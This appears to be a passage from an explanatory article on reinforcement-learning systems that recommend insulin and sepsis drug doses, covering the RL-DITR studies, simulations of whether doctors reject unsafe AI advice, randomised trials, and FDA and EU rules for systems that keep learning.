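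An insulin-dosing system called RL-DITR has gone further. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed and tested it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). Its patient model predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin, and its policy learns by trying doses on that model and by imitating doctors. The model's predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0, so imitating doctors is an important safeguard.

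The first comparison with doctors used the records of 40 patients. Fifteen doctors and the system each recommended doses, and a panel of experts supplied the reference doses. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior doctors. This shows that the system could reproduce expert practice, but a system that had found better doses than the experts would have scored badly.

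In a second review, experts compared the system's plans for 45 patients with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. Wang and colleagues then installed the system in a hospital, where endocrinologists reviewed its plans for 20 patients at the bedside. In a repeat review, the endocrinologists adopted 77.5% of the plans.

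Finally, the system guided insulin treatment for 16 patients over five days. Doctors could refuse its advice but followed 90% of it. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. Time below the range hardly changed, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

This trial had no control group. The patients were in hospital because their diabetes was poorly controlled, and regular meals and daily specialist care would probably have lowered their blood sugar under any sensible dosing plan. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but with so few patients, the true risk over five days could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept and call for a larger randomised one.

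### Do doctors catch unsafe advice?

Developers often rely on doctors to refuse bad recommendations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. For each of six sepsis cases, the doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, with doses that were far too high or far too low.

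The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% given for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also counts cases where the doctor let the recommendation stand and asked for a senior opinion. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

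If doctors refused advice at these rates on a real ward, and 2% of recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones in every 1,000. They would also stop about 284 safe ones, so only one refusal in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. The actual rates could well be worse. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses are easier to catch than moderate errors, and the doctors in the simulation had no time pressure. A third of the advice they saw was unsafe, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be of a system that is nearly always right.

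Explanations of the AI's advice may not help much. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the same doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but hardly more often at the explanations beside it. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a real difference.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer. Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's suggestion chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from those of doctors who saw no suggestion. The average difference was similar, at 85 mL an hour, when doctors also saw a list of the measurements that most influenced the suggestion. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely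 to follow the advice, so asking doctors whether an explanation is useful is a poor way to test whether it affects what they prescribe.

### The policy that patients receive

When doctors can refuse advice, patients receive a mixture of the learned policy and usual care. Let $q(s,a)$ be the probability that a doctor accepts treatment $a$ in state $s$. If a doctor who refuses returns to the clinicians' policy $b$, the delivered policy is

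$$\pi_{\text{delivered}}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)+b(a\mid s)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\bigl[1-q(s,a')\bigr]$$

Suppose the learned policy always recommends a vasopressor in some state, doctors usually give one to 40% of such patients, and they accept half of the recommendations. By this formula, 70% of patients get the drug. But the formula assumes that refusals are unrelated to what the doctor would have done without the advice. If doctors accept the advice for the 40% they would have treated and for only another 10%, half of the patients get the drug. The acceptance rate is still 50%, but the advice changed treatment for only one patient in ten. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a system influences care, particularly if the system learned by imitating doctors, as RL-DITR partly did. Recording the doctor's intended dose before showing the advice, as planned in XP1,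 lets researchers count the decisions that changed.

When doctors follow only some of a policy's advice, the results can be better or worse than if they followed all of it. Suppose that following the advice would raise survival by 5 percentage points in 70% of patients and lower it by 10 points in the rest, an average gain of 0.5 points. If doctors refuse 83% of the harmful advice and 29% of the helpful advice, as in the simulation, the gain rises to about 2 points. But if the helpful advice looks strange to them, and they refuse 83% of it and 29% of the harmful advice, survival falls by about 1.5 points. An off-policy estimate for the original policy does not apply to either case.

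Doctors can also accept only part of a recommendation. A policy might recommend less fluid because it also recommends starting a vasopressor. A doctor who accepts the lower fluid dose but refuses the vasopressor could leave low blood pressure untreated, the first hazard in Festor and colleagues' list.

### Randomised trials of dosing advice

A randomised trial measures the effect of a system as doctors use it, including when they reject its recommendations. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* tested a system from some of the researchers behind RL-DITR, though the paper cites a different study for the algorithm and doesn't describe it as reinforcement learning. At three Chinese hospitals, 149 patients received five days of insulin dosing either from the system, with doctors confirming each dose, or from senior endocrinologists alone. Blood sugar was in the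 target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% without it. The difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0) met the trial's standard of ruling out a loss of more than 6 points.

The doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so patients received almost exactly what it advised. The system could help hospitals that have few specialists, but the trial took place on specialist wards. It also lasted five days, which is too short to show an effect on the complications of diabetes.

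The wider evidence is still limited. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials from a search up to July 2026, one of which had six participants. It lists decision support, dose calculators and automated insulin delivery among the technologies tested, but does not name reinforcement learning as a category. A more recent reinforcement learning system, GLUCOSE, recommends insulin doses after heart surgery. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* describes a comparison with clinicians' actual practice and presents use in live hospital records as a future step.

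Trials of other kinds of software show why the earlier stages can't replace this one. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions without significantly changing patients' short-term outcomes, so a panel reviewing only the decisions would have missed the lack of a significant effect on patients.

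### Regulation and systems that keep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support for health professionals. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. According to FDA guidance, professionals may be unable to do this when a decision is urgent. A system that recommends vasopressor doses for patients in shock would therefore probably need FDA review, even if doctors made every final decision.

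The European Union's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. These products must still comply with those laws in the meantime.

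Regulators usually assess a fixed version of a device, and a significant change may require a new application. Under the FDA's guidance on planned changes, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan could suit a system that its developers retrain once a year and test before release.

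A system that updates itself after every few patients is much harder to regulate. Small losses can add up. If each of ten updates passes a test that allows survival to fall one percentage point below the previous version's, survival under the final policy could be 10 points lower than under the one the regulator approved. Comparing each update with the approved version would prevent this, but only if the tests can measure survival accurately.

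The system's own influence also distorts the data it learns from. Suppose its advice has no effect on survival. Doctors follow it for 80 patients, of whom 10% die, and refuse it for 20 who look worse, of whom 40% die. If the records don't show why the doctors refused, the system will wrongly estimate that following its advice cuts the risk of death by 30 percentage points. If doctors almost always accept the advice, the records contain few alternatives to compare it with. In the insulin trial, doctors departed from the advice only eight times in 760, far too few to show whether different doses would work better. The system could randomise some doses to find out, but routine care would then become a trial.

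A developer can repeat hazard tests after every update and silent running after larger ones. Repeating a randomised trial each time would take too long, so a system that kept changing could soon use a policy whose effect on patients no trial had measured.
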